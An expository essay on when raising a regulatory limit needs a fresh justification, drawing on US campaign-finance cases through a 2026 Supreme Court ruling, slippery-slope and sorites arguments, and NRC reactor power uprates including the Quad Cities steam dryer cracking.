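# Whether Raising a Regulatory Limit Requires a New Justification

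## Limits, raises and the reasons behind them

A regulatory limit is a number that a government, court or company sets for an activity, such as the weight of a lorry on a bridge, the size of a campaign donation or the heat output of a nuclear reactor. Whoever sets the limit normally gives a reason for it. Officials often raise the limit years later. Some offer a new justification, meaning reasons and evidence about the newly permitted amounts, while others only cite the original reason. Courts, engineers, legislators and AI companies have disagreed about when the original reason is enough.

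The answer depends partly on the kind of limit. A cap is a limit that nobody may exceed. Under American product-safety law, for example, no accessible part of a children's product may contain more than 100 parts per million of lead. Anyone may cross a trigger threshold, but doing so brings extra duties. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025) describes such a threshold as a simple decision rule, under which whoever exceeds a set value of some quantity receives closer scrutiny. Its examples include American banks, which come under heightened Federal Reserve supervision once they hold $250 billion in assets, and AI models, on which several governments have placed duties according to training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model.

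The band is the range between a limit's old value and its new one. If Congress raised the lead cap from 100 to 125 parts per million, a toy with 110 would become legal. If it raised the bank threshold from $250 billion to $300 billion, a bank with $270 billion in assets would continue the same business without the extra supervision.

The type of limit affects what evidence is available about the range between the old limit and the new one. Under a cap, nobody has lawfully operated in that range, so evidence must come from tests, calculations or places with a looser rule. Under a trigger threshold, the regulator may have years of reports from the firms that a raise would exempt, but those reports cover only how the firms behaved while they were being watched.

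### Four relations between a raise and the original reason

Some raises, called margin raises, stay within a range that the original analysis already covered. Suppose an engineer calculates that a small road bridge can carry 16 tonnes with the full safety reserve the building code requires, and the council, expecting only vans, sets the limit at 10. If the council later raises the limit to 12, the old calculation still covers it, provided the bridge has not rusted in the meantime. The safety reserve is not part of this margin, though it is easy to mistake for it. The bridge might not collapse until 32 tonnes, but the engineer kept the distance between 16 and 32 to allow for bad welds and overloaded lorries. A raise to 20 would use up some of that protection, and the original calculation would not justify it.

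A tracking raise moves a limit in line with a measured quantity so that the limit keeps its purpose. For example, a firm might let travelling staff spend 40 euros on dinner, then raise the allowance to 50 when restaurant prices rise by 25%. The allowance's purpose is still to cover one ordinary dinner, so the only evidence the firm needs is the price figures. Most disputes over tracking raises are therefore about which measure to use. If prices in general rose by only 15%, an accountant could say that tracking supports a raise to 46 euros and that the other 4 need a separate justification.

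Some limits could just as well have been set a little higher or lower. For example, a library might lend each member up to ten books at a time to keep its shelves full, and the librarian might later raise the limit to twelve. No analysis covered twelve, and nothing measurable has changed. The librarian's only justification is that the original reason supports twelve about as well as ten. Disagreement over whether a raise needs a new justification is sharpest in cases like this.

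Finally, a raise may rest on a different reason from the original limit. For example, a town limits traffic outside a primary school to 30 kilometres an hour to protect children crossing the road, and later raises the limit to 50 because the buses run late. Punctual buses may well have some value, but the original reason doesn't support the raise, and it counts against it as long as children still cross there. The council therefore has to explain what it expects to happen to the children at the higher speed and why keeping the buses on time justifies that. If the school had closed, the raise would be much easier to justify.

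In practice, raises mix these types. Officials also have some incentive to present one type as another, because people argue less over a "price adjustment" than over a change of purpose.

### The argument that the original reason is enough

Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes gave the best-known statement of this view in a case about mortgages. Kentucky taxed the recording of a mortgage at 20 cents per $100 of debt but exempted debts due within five years. Louisville Gas & Electric, which had issued $18,805,000 of thirty-year bonds, owed about $37,600 and sued. In *Louisville Gas & Electric Co. v. Coleman* (1928), reported in the U.S. Supreme Court's *United States Reports Volume 277* (1929), five of the nine justices sided with the company. Justice George Sutherland wrote for them that two loans might be identical except that one ran for 60 months and the other for 59. He thought Kentucky could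 charge the shorter loan proportionately less, but could not tax one in full and exempt the other.

Holmes and three colleagues dissented. Nobody doubts that the law may treat night differently from day, or childhood from maturity, but each shades into the other, so somebody has to pick a point between them. Any such point looks arbitrary on its own, since one a little to either side would serve about as well. Because a line is necessary and neither mathematics nor logic can locate it exactly, Holmes concluded that a court should accept the legislature's choice unless it is "very wide of any reasonable mark." Justice Louis Brandeis listed similar lines that the Court had let stand, including a rule that allowed railways under 50 miles long, but not longer ones, to heat passenger cars with stoves.

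Holmes lost that vote, but earlier and later decisions of the Court supported his view. In *Dominion Hotel, Inc. v. Arizona* (1919), the Court called the drawing of lines between differences of degree "the constant business of the law." In *Federal Communications Commission v. Beach Communications, Inc.* (1993), it held that a legislature need not state its reasons, that it may address a problem in steps, and that the "precise coordinates" of the line it draws are "virtually unreviewable."

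On this argument, Kentucky's reason for taxing long loans, that large bond issues differ from small loans to needy borrowers, never favoured five years over five and a half. If the legislature had written five and a half at the start, Holmes would have accepted it on the same grounds. So raising the limit later does not contradict the original reason, and anyone who demands evidence about the extra six months is asking for something the first limit never had.

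I think this step proves less than it seems to.

Holmes was deciding whether a court should strike a line down, which is a question about who gets to choose. A legislature can win in court even if it moved its line for no good reason. Holmes also argued that a line has to go somewhere, but once a line exists, that need is met and gives nobody a reason to move it. His test still rules out a number that is "very wide" of the mark. The original reason for the line determines the mark, so a court applying the test to a fifth raise would have to compare the fifth number with that reason, not with the fourth number.

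Leaving a limit unchanged is also a choice. American firms with less than $500,000 in annual revenue are exempt from certain federal record-keeping duties. If prices double and Congress does nothing, those duties will apply to firms half as large in real terms as before. Requiring reasons for raises but never for inaction lets this drift go unexamined. Bommasani and colleagues make a related point about AI. Most risks vary continuously while thresholds are discrete, and the measurable quantity is only a proxy for the risk, so policymakers need ways to update the threshold or replace the measure before the rule becomes hard to change. Drift can also be a reason to lower a limit. Bommasani and colleagues note that developers keep getting more out of each unit of compute, so a regulator who cared about a fixed level of ability would have to lower a compute threshold over time. Drift is therefore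 a good reason to review old limits regularly, but not to raise them without a review.

### The argument for a fresh justification

The argument that a limit "could as well have been a little higher" is a problem because someone can repeat it after every raise. Philosophers call this pattern the sorites paradox, from the Greek word for a heap, and usually credit it to Eubulides in the fourth century BC. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* sets it out as a chain of small inferences that each look harmless but lead to an absurd conclusion. One grain of wheat does not make a heap. If one grain does not, two do not; if two do not, three do not; and so on, until a million grains do not make a heap.

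The sorites puzzle arises when values lie along a scale, neighbouring values barely differ, and a word applies to the first value but not the last. "Safe" fits this pattern when it describes doses, speeds or loads. If "safe" replaces "not a heap" in the argument, a series of small steps leads from a safe dose to the conclusion that a lethal dose is safe.

Philosophers disagree about where a chain of small steps breaks. Epistemicists hold that a sharp boundary exists but that we cannot discover it. Supervaluationists count a statement as true only if it holds on every acceptable way of making the vague word precise. On their account, some step in the chain must fail, although nobody can name which one. Both reject the general premise that a small step never makes a difference. The small size of a raise therefore cannot justify it by itself, because the same reasoning would justify every later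 small raise too. The justification must also address how the new limit relates to the reason for the original one.

The same reasoning also works in reverse, so the paradox is not an argument for low limits. If grains are removed one at a time from a heap of a million, the reasoning ends by calling a single grain a heap. Likewise, a regulator who tightened a limit by small unexplained steps could reach zero.

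A simpler objection is that the evidence for the old limit may not support a higher one. For example, a trial may find a medicine safe at doses up to 10 milligrams, but no patient in it took the 12.5 milligrams that doctors now want to give. If harm grows smoothly with the dose, extrapolating a little past the data is reasonable. If the liver copes up to some point and then fails, the trial cannot show where that point is. Supporters of gradual raises can reasonably reply that each step can produce evidence for the next. Regulators could permit 12.5 milligrams and monitor patients before considering 15. But this works only if someone does the monitoring and the harm appears before the next raise. If the limit rises every year, a side effect that takes ten years to develop will not appear in time.

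*The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope*, by the law professor Eugene Volokh, published in the *Harvard Law Review* in 2003, offers several explanations for why people let unexplained steps accumulate. The draft (Volokh, 2002) defines a slippery slope broadly, as any case in which a decision you might like makes it materially more likely that others will bring about one you oppose. The mechanism closest to rising limits is tolerance of small changes, which Volokh later presented in *Small Change Tolerance Slippery Slopes (Reposted)* on his group blog, The Volokh Conspiracy. People who would have paid attention to a move from 0 straight to E may pay little attention to the moves from 0 to A and from A to B. He illustrates this with the frog that fails to notice slowly heating water, but admits he has not checked whether real frogs behave that way.

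His explanation holds even if everyone acts sensibly. Voters and legislators have limited time, so it makes sense for them to focus on big questions and defer to institutions they trust on small ones. Journalists prefer a new story to the sixth or seventh step in an old one. Small changes with intense backers therefore tend to get through. Raised limits often have such backers, since the firms inside the band gain a good deal and everyone else loses a little.

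Judges can also widen a rule in small steps. In The Volokh Conspiracy's *Judicial-Judicial Small Change Tolerance Slippery Slopes and the Extension of Precedent*, Volokh describes how a vague rule leaves a zone of decisions that most observers will find reasonable. The rule can then move from A to D even if no judge would have gone there directly, and judges who are used to defending their rulings as faithful to precedent may come to say the rule was always that wide. This is Holmes's zone of acceptable lines, except that the zone moves after each decision. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Attitude-Altering Slippery Slopes* describes another mechanism. People tend to infer from a rule's existence that its justification is sound, and then accept further proposals that rest on the same justification. A raise that passed without scrutiny can therefore make the original reason look stronger than it was.

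Volokh argues mainly from hypothetical cases, which show how such slides could happen but not how often they do. As a counterexample, he notes that people who hate any tax increase may fight ten increases of two percentage points harder than a single jump from 20% to 40%. People may also block a sensible first step because they fear the later ones. He suggests that firm constitutional rights can ease this problem, since voters accept a modest restriction more readily when they know that the courts will stop a severe one. A dependable requirement to justify each raise in a limit might likewise make the first raise safer to agree to.

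Small raises compound. Ten successive raises of 25% multiply a limit by about 9.3, so a limit that begins at 100 ends at 931. If each raise had instead added 25% of the original limit, the final limit would be 350. The tenth raise alone adds 186, nearly twice the original limit, and its sponsor can still truthfully call it the usual 25%.

Suppose a limit of 100 is raised by 25% ten times. If the original analysis covered everything up to 200, the first three raises are margin raises, because they stay within what was analysed, and the fourth, to 244, is not. If the limit was a sum of money and was raised once a year while prices rose by 3% a year, tracking prices would account for a factor of about 1.3, and the remaining factor of about 6.9 would need another reason. Economists use the term "ratchet" for a process in which each change becomes the base for the next, with little or no reversal.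 Reversal gets harder as the series goes on, because the cut needed to restore the first limit grows from 20% after one raise to 89% after ten.

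## Campaign contribution limits in the United States: an old reason applied to new amounts

American law caps how much one person may give to a candidate for Congress or the presidency. The cap was $1,000 per election when Congress set it in 1974. In 2026 it is $3,500, or $7,000 for a donor who gives in both the primary and the general election. The main reason for the cap has hardly changed since then. A candidate who needs a large donation may repay it with a vote or a decision, and voters who see large donations may suspect such a deal even when there is none.

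Congress had a recent example to work from, which Justice Elena Kagan retold in her dissent in *National Republican Senatorial Committee v. Federal Election Commission* (2026). President Nixon's administration had decided against raising government price supports for milk. Nixon changed his mind after meeting dairy industry leaders, but told aides that the dairymen must first reaffirm a $2 million pledge to his campaign. They agreed, the White House announced the increase, and the money began to arrive. The pledge was two thousand times the limit Congress then chose. The episode is a strong argument for having a limit, but it is no basis for choosing between $1,000 and $2,000.

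Senator James Buckley of New York, the former presidential candidate Eugene McCarthy and several others challenged the law in January 1975. They argued that the First Amendment, which protects free speech, also protects the money that pays for it. A year later, in *Buckley v. Valeo*, the Supreme Court struck down the limits on what candidates and their supporters could spend, because such limits directly reduce how much people can say. It upheld the $1,000 limit on donations, since a donor who has given the maximum can still argue and volunteer for the candidate. The Court called donation limits one of the law's "primary weapons against the reality or appearance of improper influence," according to a case summary by the Federal Election Commission (FEC), which enforces the law.

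The government had to show that the limit was "closely drawn" to match a "sufficiently important interest." Preventing corruption was important enough, but the $1,000 figure was harder to defend, because a $2,000 limit might have prevented just as much corruption. The justices said that they had "no scalpel to probe" that choice, and that a difference in degree matters only once it amounts to a difference in kind. So they asked only whether $1,000 was so low that candidates could no longer raise enough to campaign effectively, and they found no sign that it was.

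This resembles Holmes's argument about drawing lines, and it has the same gap. Judges cannot tell whether a $2,000 limit would work as well as a $1,000 limit, but that does not mean it would. Congress can investigate the question by holding hearings and studying donors' records. The anti-corruption reason alone does not favour a raise, because a smaller donation always tempts a candidate less than a larger one. Anyone who wants a higher limit needs another reason, such as inflation or the cost of campaigning.

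### What the limit is worth

Congress left the limit at $1,000 for 28 years. The Bipartisan Campaign Reform Act of 2002 doubled it to $2,000, starting with the 2004 elections, and tied it to consumer prices. The FEC now adjusts it every two years. It had reached $2,300 by 2007, when *Davis v. Federal Election Commission*, which the Supreme Court decided in 2008, was in the courts.

The table below uses annual averages of the American consumer price index and rounds the converted sums to the nearest $10.

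| Year | Limit per election | Sum with the buying power of $1,000 in 1974 | Limit in 1974 dollars |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | $1,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| 2002 | $1,000 | $3,650 | $270 |
| 2003 | $2,000 | $3,730 | $540 |
| 2007 | $2,300 | $4,210 | $550 |
| 2025 | $3,500 | $6,530 | $540 |

The limit has therefore more than tripled in dollars but fallen by almost half in real terms. Nearly all of the loss came before 2002. The doubling recovered part of it, and indexing has since kept the limit's real value roughly steady.

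The same law also capped what a party could spend together with its own candidates, and Congress indexed those caps to inflation from 1974. The cap for most House candidates started at $10,000. By 2026 it had risen by the same factor of 6.5, to $65,300, according to the Supreme Court. If Congress had also indexed the limit on individual donors from 1974, each could now give about $6,500 per election.

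The 2002 doubling was a tracking raise, as defined earlier, though it fell well short of full tracking. If $1,000 was acceptable in 1974 and consumer prices are the right measure, nobody needed new evidence that $2,000 was acceptable in 2003. The same is true of each adjustment since.

Both conditions are debatable, though. Consumer prices measure what households pay for things like food and rent, but the danger of corruption depends on how much a donation helps a campaign. Kagan notes in a footnote that a dollar goes further in a race for a lower office, so a donor can buy a favour there with less money. By that reasoning, the limit should follow the cost of campaigning and vary by office, but the federal limit is the same for a House seat and the presidency.

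The starting year matters just as much. A member of Congress who proposed a $6,500 limit could accurately call it a return to the 1974 limit, adjusted for consumer prices, and an opponent could accurately call it an 86% raise from the current limit. But candidates have run for decades under a limit worth much less than the original, and their experience is evidence about whether they need its full value restored.

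### How much new evidence an old reason needs

Missouri's legislature passed its own donation limits in 1994. The limits rose with prices, and by 1998 they ran from $275 for a state representative to $1,075 for statewide offices such as auditor. Zev David Fredman, who wanted the Republican nomination for auditor, had received $1,075 from a political committee, Shrink Missouri Government PAC. The committee wanted to give more, and it and Fredman sued.

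A federal appeals court sided with the challengers, in effect requiring a new justification for Missouri's limits. It refused to assume that the scandals behind the 1974 law proved anything about Missouri in the 1990s, and it asked for evidence that donations above the state's limits had caused real problems.

In *Nixon v. Shrink Missouri Government PAC* (2000), six Supreme Court justices disagreed. Justice David Souter wrote that the amount of evidence a court needs will "vary up or down with the novelty and plausibility of the justification raised." The fear that large donations corrupt politicians was neither new nor far-fetched, and *Buckley* had already accepted it, so Missouri could rely on fairly thin evidence of its own. The state kept no legislative history, but it offered a state senator's sworn statement that large donations had a real potential to buy votes. The courts had also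 noted press reports, including one about a state treasurer who placed most of Missouri's banking business with a bank that had given his campaign $20,000. In an earlier vote, 74% of Missouri's voters had backed even stricter limits.

None of this evidence concerned donations of $1,100 or $1,500. The cases in the record involved sums from $20,000 to $420,000. Souter used them to show that the reason applied in Missouri, and he relied on the Court's refusal in *Buckley* to fine-tune contribution limits to justify the amount. He added that the state might need more proof if challengers produced serious evidence against the accepted reason. The challengers had cited academic studies suggesting that donations do not change politicians' positions, but other studies suggested that they do.

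Justice Clarence Thomas, in dissent, accused the majority of "hiding behind" *Buckley*, which he wanted to overrule. The Supreme Court nevertheless repeated Souter's rule three years later in *McConnell v. Federal Election Commission* (2003) and applied it to large gifts to national parties.

Fredman and the committee had also argued that if $1,000 was the lowest limit *Buckley* allowed, inflation had made $1,075 too low by the late 1990s. Souter replied that *Buckley* had set no minimum in dollars. The test was whether candidates could still raise enough to be heard, and Missouri's candidates could. In the 1994 race for auditor, before any limits applied, 97.62% of donors had given $2,000 or less.

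Souter's rule suggests that a legislature raising a limit needs little new proof if it keeps its accepted reason, and more if it changes that reason. But the rule gives little guidance on the amount. A familiar and plausible reason may not support the amount chosen, as the Court found in a case from Vermont.

### A limit too low for its reason

Vermont's Act 64, passed in 1997, allowed a donor to give a candidate for governor $400 over a two-year election cycle, or $200 per election. The limits for state legislative candidates were lower. The state defended these limits with the reason the Supreme Court had accepted in *Buckley*.

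In *Randall v. Sorrell* (2006), six Supreme Court justices voted to strike the limits down. Justice Stephen Breyer, who wrote the main opinion, repeated that judges cannot determine the exact right amount and normally defer to legislators on such figures, but he held that there must be a lower bound. He reasoned that the goal of preventing corruption does not justify ever lower limits, because very low limits can stop challengers from raising enough to compete with officeholders, who are already well known.

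Breyer looked for danger signs before examining the evidence closely. Vermont's limit for governor was the lowest in the country. It came to about $57 per election in 1976 dollars, compared with the $1,000 limit in *Buckley*. The expert for those challenging the law calculated that the limits would have cost Republican challengers in close 1998 legislative races between 18% and 53% of their campaign income. The state's expert replied that few donations in the average race exceeded the limits. Breyer thought this missed the point, because most races are not close and close ones cost far more.

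Breyer also objected that Vermont had not indexed its limits to inflation, which had cut their value by about 20% since 1997. Only legislators could stop the decline, and as incumbents they might be slow to help their challengers raise money. He thus treated the lack of increases to match inflation as a defect in the limits.

His last objection bears most directly on whether an old reason can justify a new amount. He found no "special justification" for limits so low. Vermont had not shown that corruption was worse there than in other states, and it relied on the same reason that had supported the $1,000 limit. A donation of $250 or $450 seemed less likely to corrupt than the much larger sums in earlier cases. The old reason had justified a range of limits without new proof, but Vermont's limits fell below that range.

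The law professor Richard Briffault notes in *WRTL and Randall* that the Court had never before found donation limits too low. It remains unclear how firm the boundary is, since only Chief Justice John Roberts and Justice Samuel Alito joined Breyer's reasoning on the donation limits, and the other three justices in the majority agreed only with the result. Breyer's comparison with the value of $1,000 in 1976 is also in tension with Souter's refusal to measure limits that way six years earlier, although Breyer used it as a warning sign and Souter had rejected it as a fixed rule. Richard Hasen, in *The Newer Incoherence*, calls the apparent coherence of the Vermont opinion "illusory" and describes the opinion as an attempt to judge limits by their effect on political competition.

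### A raise for one side only

The 2002 law also raised the limit for candidates who faced a rich opponent, in a provision known as the Millionaire's Amendment. The FEC compared how much of their own money the candidates had spent, with an adjustment for other fundraising. If the gap passed $350,000 in a House race, the candidate who had spent less could accept donations of up to three times the normal limit, or $6,900 instead of $2,300 at the 2007 rates. That candidate's party could also spend without limit in coordination with the campaign. The normal limits still applied to the rich candidate.

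Jack Davis, a Democrat from New York, ran for the House in 2004 and 2006, mostly with his own money, and lost both times. In 2006 he spent $2.3 million. The amendment would have let his opponent raise nearly $1.5 million in larger donations, but the opponent kept to the normal limits. Davis sued over the unequal limits, and in 2008 five Supreme Court justices agreed with him.

Alito wrote for the majority that the rule penalised a candidate for spending his own money on speech, and that preventing corruption could not justify the penalty. *Buckley* had already explained that a candidate who pays for his own campaign depends less on donors, so he owes fewer favours. Raising the limit for only one candidate also weakened the reason for the ordinary limit. If a $6,900 donation was safe for one candidate to accept, it is hard to see why preventing corruption required a $2,300 limit for the other.

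The government's real aim was to make contests between rich and less rich candidates more equal, which the Supreme Court held was not a legitimate ground for burdening speech. The government also argued that the higher limit eased the harm done by tight donation limits, but Alito answered that this argument contradicted *Buckley*.

He conceded that Davis would have had no constitutional objection if Congress had tripled the limit for all candidates, which matters for every later raise.

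### Why Congress did not have to defend the doubling

Judges review contribution limits closely because the limits restrict political speech and association. Most American laws face a much weaker test, called rational-basis review, which a law passes if it is reasonably related to some conceivable legitimate aim. The challenger must rule out every such aim, including those no legislator had in mind. Applying this test, the Supreme Court held in *Beach Communications* that legislatures need not state their reasons. If Congress raised the lead cap for toys, government lawyers could defend the change by suggesting that it would make toys cheaper, without having to prove that Congress had studied toys with lead levels between the old and new caps. Federal agencies have a stricter duty to explain the rules they write.

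The First Amendment requires the government to justify contribution limits, but it protects the people whom a limit restrains. Raising a limit for everyone loosens that restraint, so it gives donors and candidates no free-speech complaint. Some voters and candidates challenged the 2002 increases, arguing that larger donations put people without wealthy supporters at a disadvantage. In *McConnell*, the justices held that the challengers lacked standing because they had not suffered the kind of injury that lets a person sue. Congress therefore never had to show a court why $2,000 was still low enough to prevent corruption.

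Inflation would probably have been an adequate justification for the 2002 increase. It would not justify raising the limit to $50,000, but anyone who sued over that increase would face the same obstacles, so only voters and other legislators could insist on a new justification.

### The 2026 ruling on party spending

On 30 June 2026 the Court struck down the caps on what parties may spend in coordination with their candidates, such as on an advertisement that the candidate's campaign helped to plan. The caps rose with inflation and varied with the office and the voting-age population, as the FEC's *Supreme Court finds limits on coordinated party expenditures unconstitutional* (2026) explains. In 2026 they ranged from $65,300 for most House candidates to about $4.1 million for Senate candidates in the most populous state. The ruling left the $3,500 limit on donations to candidates in place.

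The justification for the party caps changed after 1974, when Congress wanted to reduce what it regarded as wasteful campaign spending. By 2001, when five justices upheld the caps, the main argument was that they stopped donors from evading the donation limit by sending money through a party. Justice Brett Kavanaugh, writing for six justices in 2026, called the original reason "entirely inadequate" under the First Amendment. He cited a precedent against reasons that government lawyers invent after the fact, but he still examined the later argument on its merits. He rejected it because other rules already guarded against such evasion. The law counts money that a donor directs through a party to a particular candidate as a donation to that candidate, and parties and candidates must publish what they receive and spend.

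Kavanaugh also refused to ask "what's the harm in allowing just one more regulation," which is the small-step argument applied to tightening. He noted that in 2014 Congress had removed its caps for recounts and other legal costs and raised the cap for presidential conventions to $20 million. He thought these changes showed that Congress was not really pursuing an anti-corruption aim, since a candidate gains as much from a paid lawyer as from a paid advertisement, though he did not rest the decision on them. As in *Davis*, a selective raise counted as evidence against the limit that remained.

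Kavanaugh also cited the experience of the states. Most let parties coordinate spending with their candidates largely as they please, and no evidence of corruption by that route had emerged there. The strength of this point depends on how easily such corruption could be detected. Defenders of the caps said violations of the rule on directed money were nearly impossible to prove, and Kavanaugh answered that public records would make suspicious donations easy to spot.

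Kagan argued in dissent that the ruling raised the donation limit in practice without changing the figure. In her example, a presidential candidate sets up a joint fundraising committee with the national party and 50 state parties. A donor may write the committee one cheque for $551,300, with $7,000 for the candidate, $44,300 for the national party and $10,000 for each state party. The state parties can pass their shares to the national party, and many have done so within a day or two. Before the ruling, the national party could spend little of this money on the candidate's bills. Now it can pay for the candidate's advertising, rent and catering without limit, so a donor can give the campaign nearly 80 times the basic limit.

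Kavanaugh replied that a party has its own interests and decides where its money goes, and that any agreement to direct it to one candidate would break the law. Kagan thought no such agreement was necessary, because a candidate could offer a vote in exchange for a cheque to the joint committee without the donor needing to know how the money moved afterwards. Spending reports from the November 2026 elections, the first general election after the ruling, should show how many candidates' campaign bills the parties have taken over, but not what donors expected in return.

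## Nuclear reactor power: small raises under the old analysis, large ones under a new one

Unlike judges weighing donation limits, engineers can calculate how hot a reactor's fuel would get at a given power and test much of that calculation in experiments. American reactor owners have been raising their power limits since the 1970s, and the evidence they must supply depends largely on the size of the increase they want.

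Each reactor's licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) limits the heat its core may produce. This limit, the licensed thermal power, is stated in megawatts thermal (MWt). The heat makes steam that drives a turbine, and about a third of it becomes electricity. The safety calculations behind the licence start from the limit, because a core that produces more heat leaves more to remove after a shutdown or an accident. An owner who wants a higher limit must therefore apply for a licence amendment, as the NRC explains, and the agency's staff review the engineering before they approve it. The industry calls such a raise a power uprate.

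NRC's *Types of Power Uprates* describes three classes. The counts and shares below are tallied from NRC's *Approved Applications for Power Uprates*, which lists 172 raises between 1977 and November 2021. Those raises added 24,089 megawatts of thermal power (MWt), or about 8,030 megawatts of electricity, roughly the output of eight large reactors.

| Class | Size of raise | Number approved | Share of added heat | What the owner relies on |
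|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measurement uncertainty recapture | Under 2% | 73 | 14% | A better meter and the existing safety analyses |
| Stretch | Up to about 7% | 65 | 35% | Spare capacity in the plant's design |
| Extended | Up to about 20% | 34 | 51% | New analyses and usually new equipment |

For a stretch raise, the owner usually changes instrument settings but no major equipment. The NRC has no guidance written for stretch raises. According to the NRC's *Regulations and Guidance for Power Uprates*, staff review them using stretch raises they have already approved and the review standard for extended raises. An extended raise may require the owner to replace the main turbines, and the application must show that the altered plant remains safe.

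### Where the smallest raise comes from

If a large pipe breaks, emergency pumps must flood the core before the fuel overheats. In 1974 the Atomic Energy Commission, the NRC's predecessor, told owners to analyze this accident as if the reactor had been running at 102% of its licensed power. Operators cannot measure the core's heat output directly, so they calculate it from the flow and temperature of the water entering the steam system. The flow reading traditionally came from a venturi, a narrowed stretch of pipe in which the pressure drops as the water speeds up. If that reading is slightly off, a reactor that appears to be at 100% may be at 102%.

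In the late 1990s suppliers began offering more accurate meters, many of which time pulses of sound through the water. A better meter allowed a higher limit at Fort Calhoun, a small reactor in Nebraska. Its licensed power was 1,500 MWt, so the accident calculation assumed 1.02 × 1,500 = 1,530 MWt. With a meter that errs by at most 0.4%, the licensed power could rise to 1,530 ÷ 1.004, or about 1,524 MWt, and the reactor still could not exceed 1,530 MWt unnoticed. The NRC approved 1,524 MWt in January 2004, a raise of 1.6%.

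This is an unusual margin raise because the reactor's 2% was a safety reserve, like the one on the bridge. An owner may use part of it only because the error it guarded against has become smaller, just as a council with an accurate weighbridge would need less reserve for overloaded lorries. So the owner needs a written analysis that already covers the higher power, a known reason for the gap between that power and the licensed one, and a measurement showing how much that reason has weakened. The measurement determines the size of the raise.

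Westinghouse, a reactor supplier, told Fort Calhoun's owner that the new meter might not be accurate enough to justify the higher limit. On 7 May 2004, before using the extra power, the owner asked to go back to 1,500 MWt, and the NRC agreed a week later.

When the NRC prepared to relax the 1974 rule, its staff searched the old hearing record and found no explanation of why the figure was 102%. The staff's 1973 proposal had said the 2% allowance was for instrument error. The 1974 rule said it was for "such uncertainties as instrumentation error," which could include other things, and nobody had recorded why the wording changed. In *Emergency Core Cooling System Evaluation Models* (2000), the final version of the relaxed rule, the NRC concluded that measurement error had been the only reason.

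That conclusion was an inference from an incomplete record, and the NRC supported it with newer evidence. Experiments since 1974 had shown that other cautious assumptions in the calculation overstated the fuel's peak temperature by hundreds of degrees Fahrenheit, while a 1% change in power would change that temperature by only about 15 degrees. This argument could have supported raises far larger than 2%, but the NRC used it only to show that the change was safe, and tied each owner's allowance to the proven accuracy of the meter. The rule did not itself raise any limit, and every owner still had to apply for an amendment.

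The agency's independent Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, in *Revision of Appendix K, "ECCS Evaluation Models," to 10 CFR Part 50* (1999), supported the principle that a margin kept for uncertainty may shrink when the uncertainty does, but objected that the staff had studied the change only for pipe-break accidents. In some plants the tighter constraint is how well the flowing water cools the fuel in normal operation, so a raise there would use up a different margin. Travers (1999), in *Revision of Part 50, Appendix K, "ECCS Evaluation Models"*, the staff paper that proposed the rule, acknowledged that many other safety analyses also assumed 102%. The NRC therefore expected each application to address them. Its guidance for the smallest class of raises covers topics including fire, flooding, loss of all mains power and cooling of the spent fuel pool.

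Small raises can still add up. Peach Bottom Unit 2 in Pennsylvania raised its licensed power by 5% in 1994, 1.62% in 2002, 12.4% in 2014 and 1.66% in 2017. The last raise took it from 3,951 to 4,016 MWt, about 22% above the original 3,293 (NRC, *Peach Bottom Atomic Power Station, Units 2 and 3*). The 2002 and 2017 raises came from better measurement. The owner could use that method again in 2017 because the 2014 raise came with new analyses that again allowed for power 2% above the licensed level.

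Engineers can see this accumulation because they often state a reactor's power as a percentage of its original licensed power. At meetings in December 2025, NRC staff and industry representatives used that measure to decide which boiling water reactors need to study whether overheated fuel would crumble and scatter. NEI's *Process Improvements for Power Uprate Reviews*, a summary by the industry's trade association, gives the threshold as 122% of original power for plants that keep their existing type of fuel and do not use it too long.

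### What the larger analysis missed at Quad Cities

On 21 December 2001 the NRC approved a 17.8% increase in the power limit, from 2,511 to 2,957 MWt, for both reactors at Quad Cities in Illinois. They are boiling water reactors, in which steam from the core goes to the turbine, so more heat means more steam moving faster through the same pipes. No earlier calculation covered that much heat. The owner, Exelon, analysed the plant with a general method already approved by the NRC, from the manufacturer, General Electric.

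Exelon and the staff also drew on earlier extended raises at three other plants, according to a 2001 letter to the NRC from its advisory committee. Those raises provided limited experience. Monticello had gone up by 6.3%, and the Hatch reactors had reached about 13% above their original power in two steps. Duane Arnold had permission to run at about 20% above its original power, but had received it only six weeks before Quad Cities received its own.

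Unit 2 began running at the higher power in March 2002. In June a cover plate broke off its steam dryer, a large metal assembly at the top of the reactor vessel that removes water droplets from the steam, and pieces went down the main steam line. Exelon fitted thicker plates with stronger welds and monitored the steam more closely. In May 2003 the steam became wetter again, and inspectors found cracks about 90 inches long and broken braces. That November, Exelon shut down Unit 1 and found a piece of its dryer missing, about 6.5 by 9 inches and half an inch thick. Workers could not find the piece, though marks on a pump suggested that it had passed through it. Vibration had also damaged a relief valve and pipe supports. NRC's *Summary of Telephone Conference with Exelon* (2004) records more cracks in Unit 2's repaired dryer after about eight months at higher power.

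The reviewers had considered the faster steam, but a speaker at a 2004 meeting of the NRC's advisory committee recalled that the concern had mostly been corrosion, not vibration and cracking. The dryer also has no safety function of its own. The NRC (2004) notified owners that both it and they had reviewed major safety equipment in detail but had given other parts less attention. It thought loose pieces were very unlikely to prevent a safe shutdown, but a dryer still has to stay intact so that no pieces come loose.

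The damage came from an unexpected acoustic resonance, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Upgrading & Uprating* (2010). The faster steam set it up much as air blown across the mouth of a bottle makes a note. Steam flow grows in proportion to power, but a resonance can appear suddenly once the flow reaches the right speed. Years of running at 2,511 MWt were therefore a poor guide to how the dryer would behave at 2,957 MWt.

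Exelon attributed the failure to the industry's lack of experience with and knowledge of this kind of vibration. The Union of Concerned Scientists (2004), an advocacy group that often criticises the NRC, took this as an admission that the company had experimented on a working reactor. The criticism is fair about the dryer, since operation at the higher power was its first real test. But dryers also cracked without power raises. Some boiling water reactors had cracks early in their lives at their original power, and John Hosler of the Electric Power Research Institute, an industry research body, made the same point to the magazine in 2010.

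The NRC's first responses were mild. It sent a special inspection team in 2003, and Exelon promised to review the information it had submitted with its application and correct it if necessary. In the January 2004 notice, the NRC asked other owners to consider the problem but required nothing of them. The licensed limit at Quad Cities stayed at 2,957 MWt, although Exelon voluntarily reduced power when the damage appeared and eventually replaced both dryers.

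The NRC set firmer conditions for later raises. When it allowed Vermont Yankee to increase power by 20% in March 2006, the amended licence required the owner to do so in stages, monitor the dryer for vibration and act on the results. Raising power in stages suits this problem because fatigue cracks appeared at Quad Cities within months.

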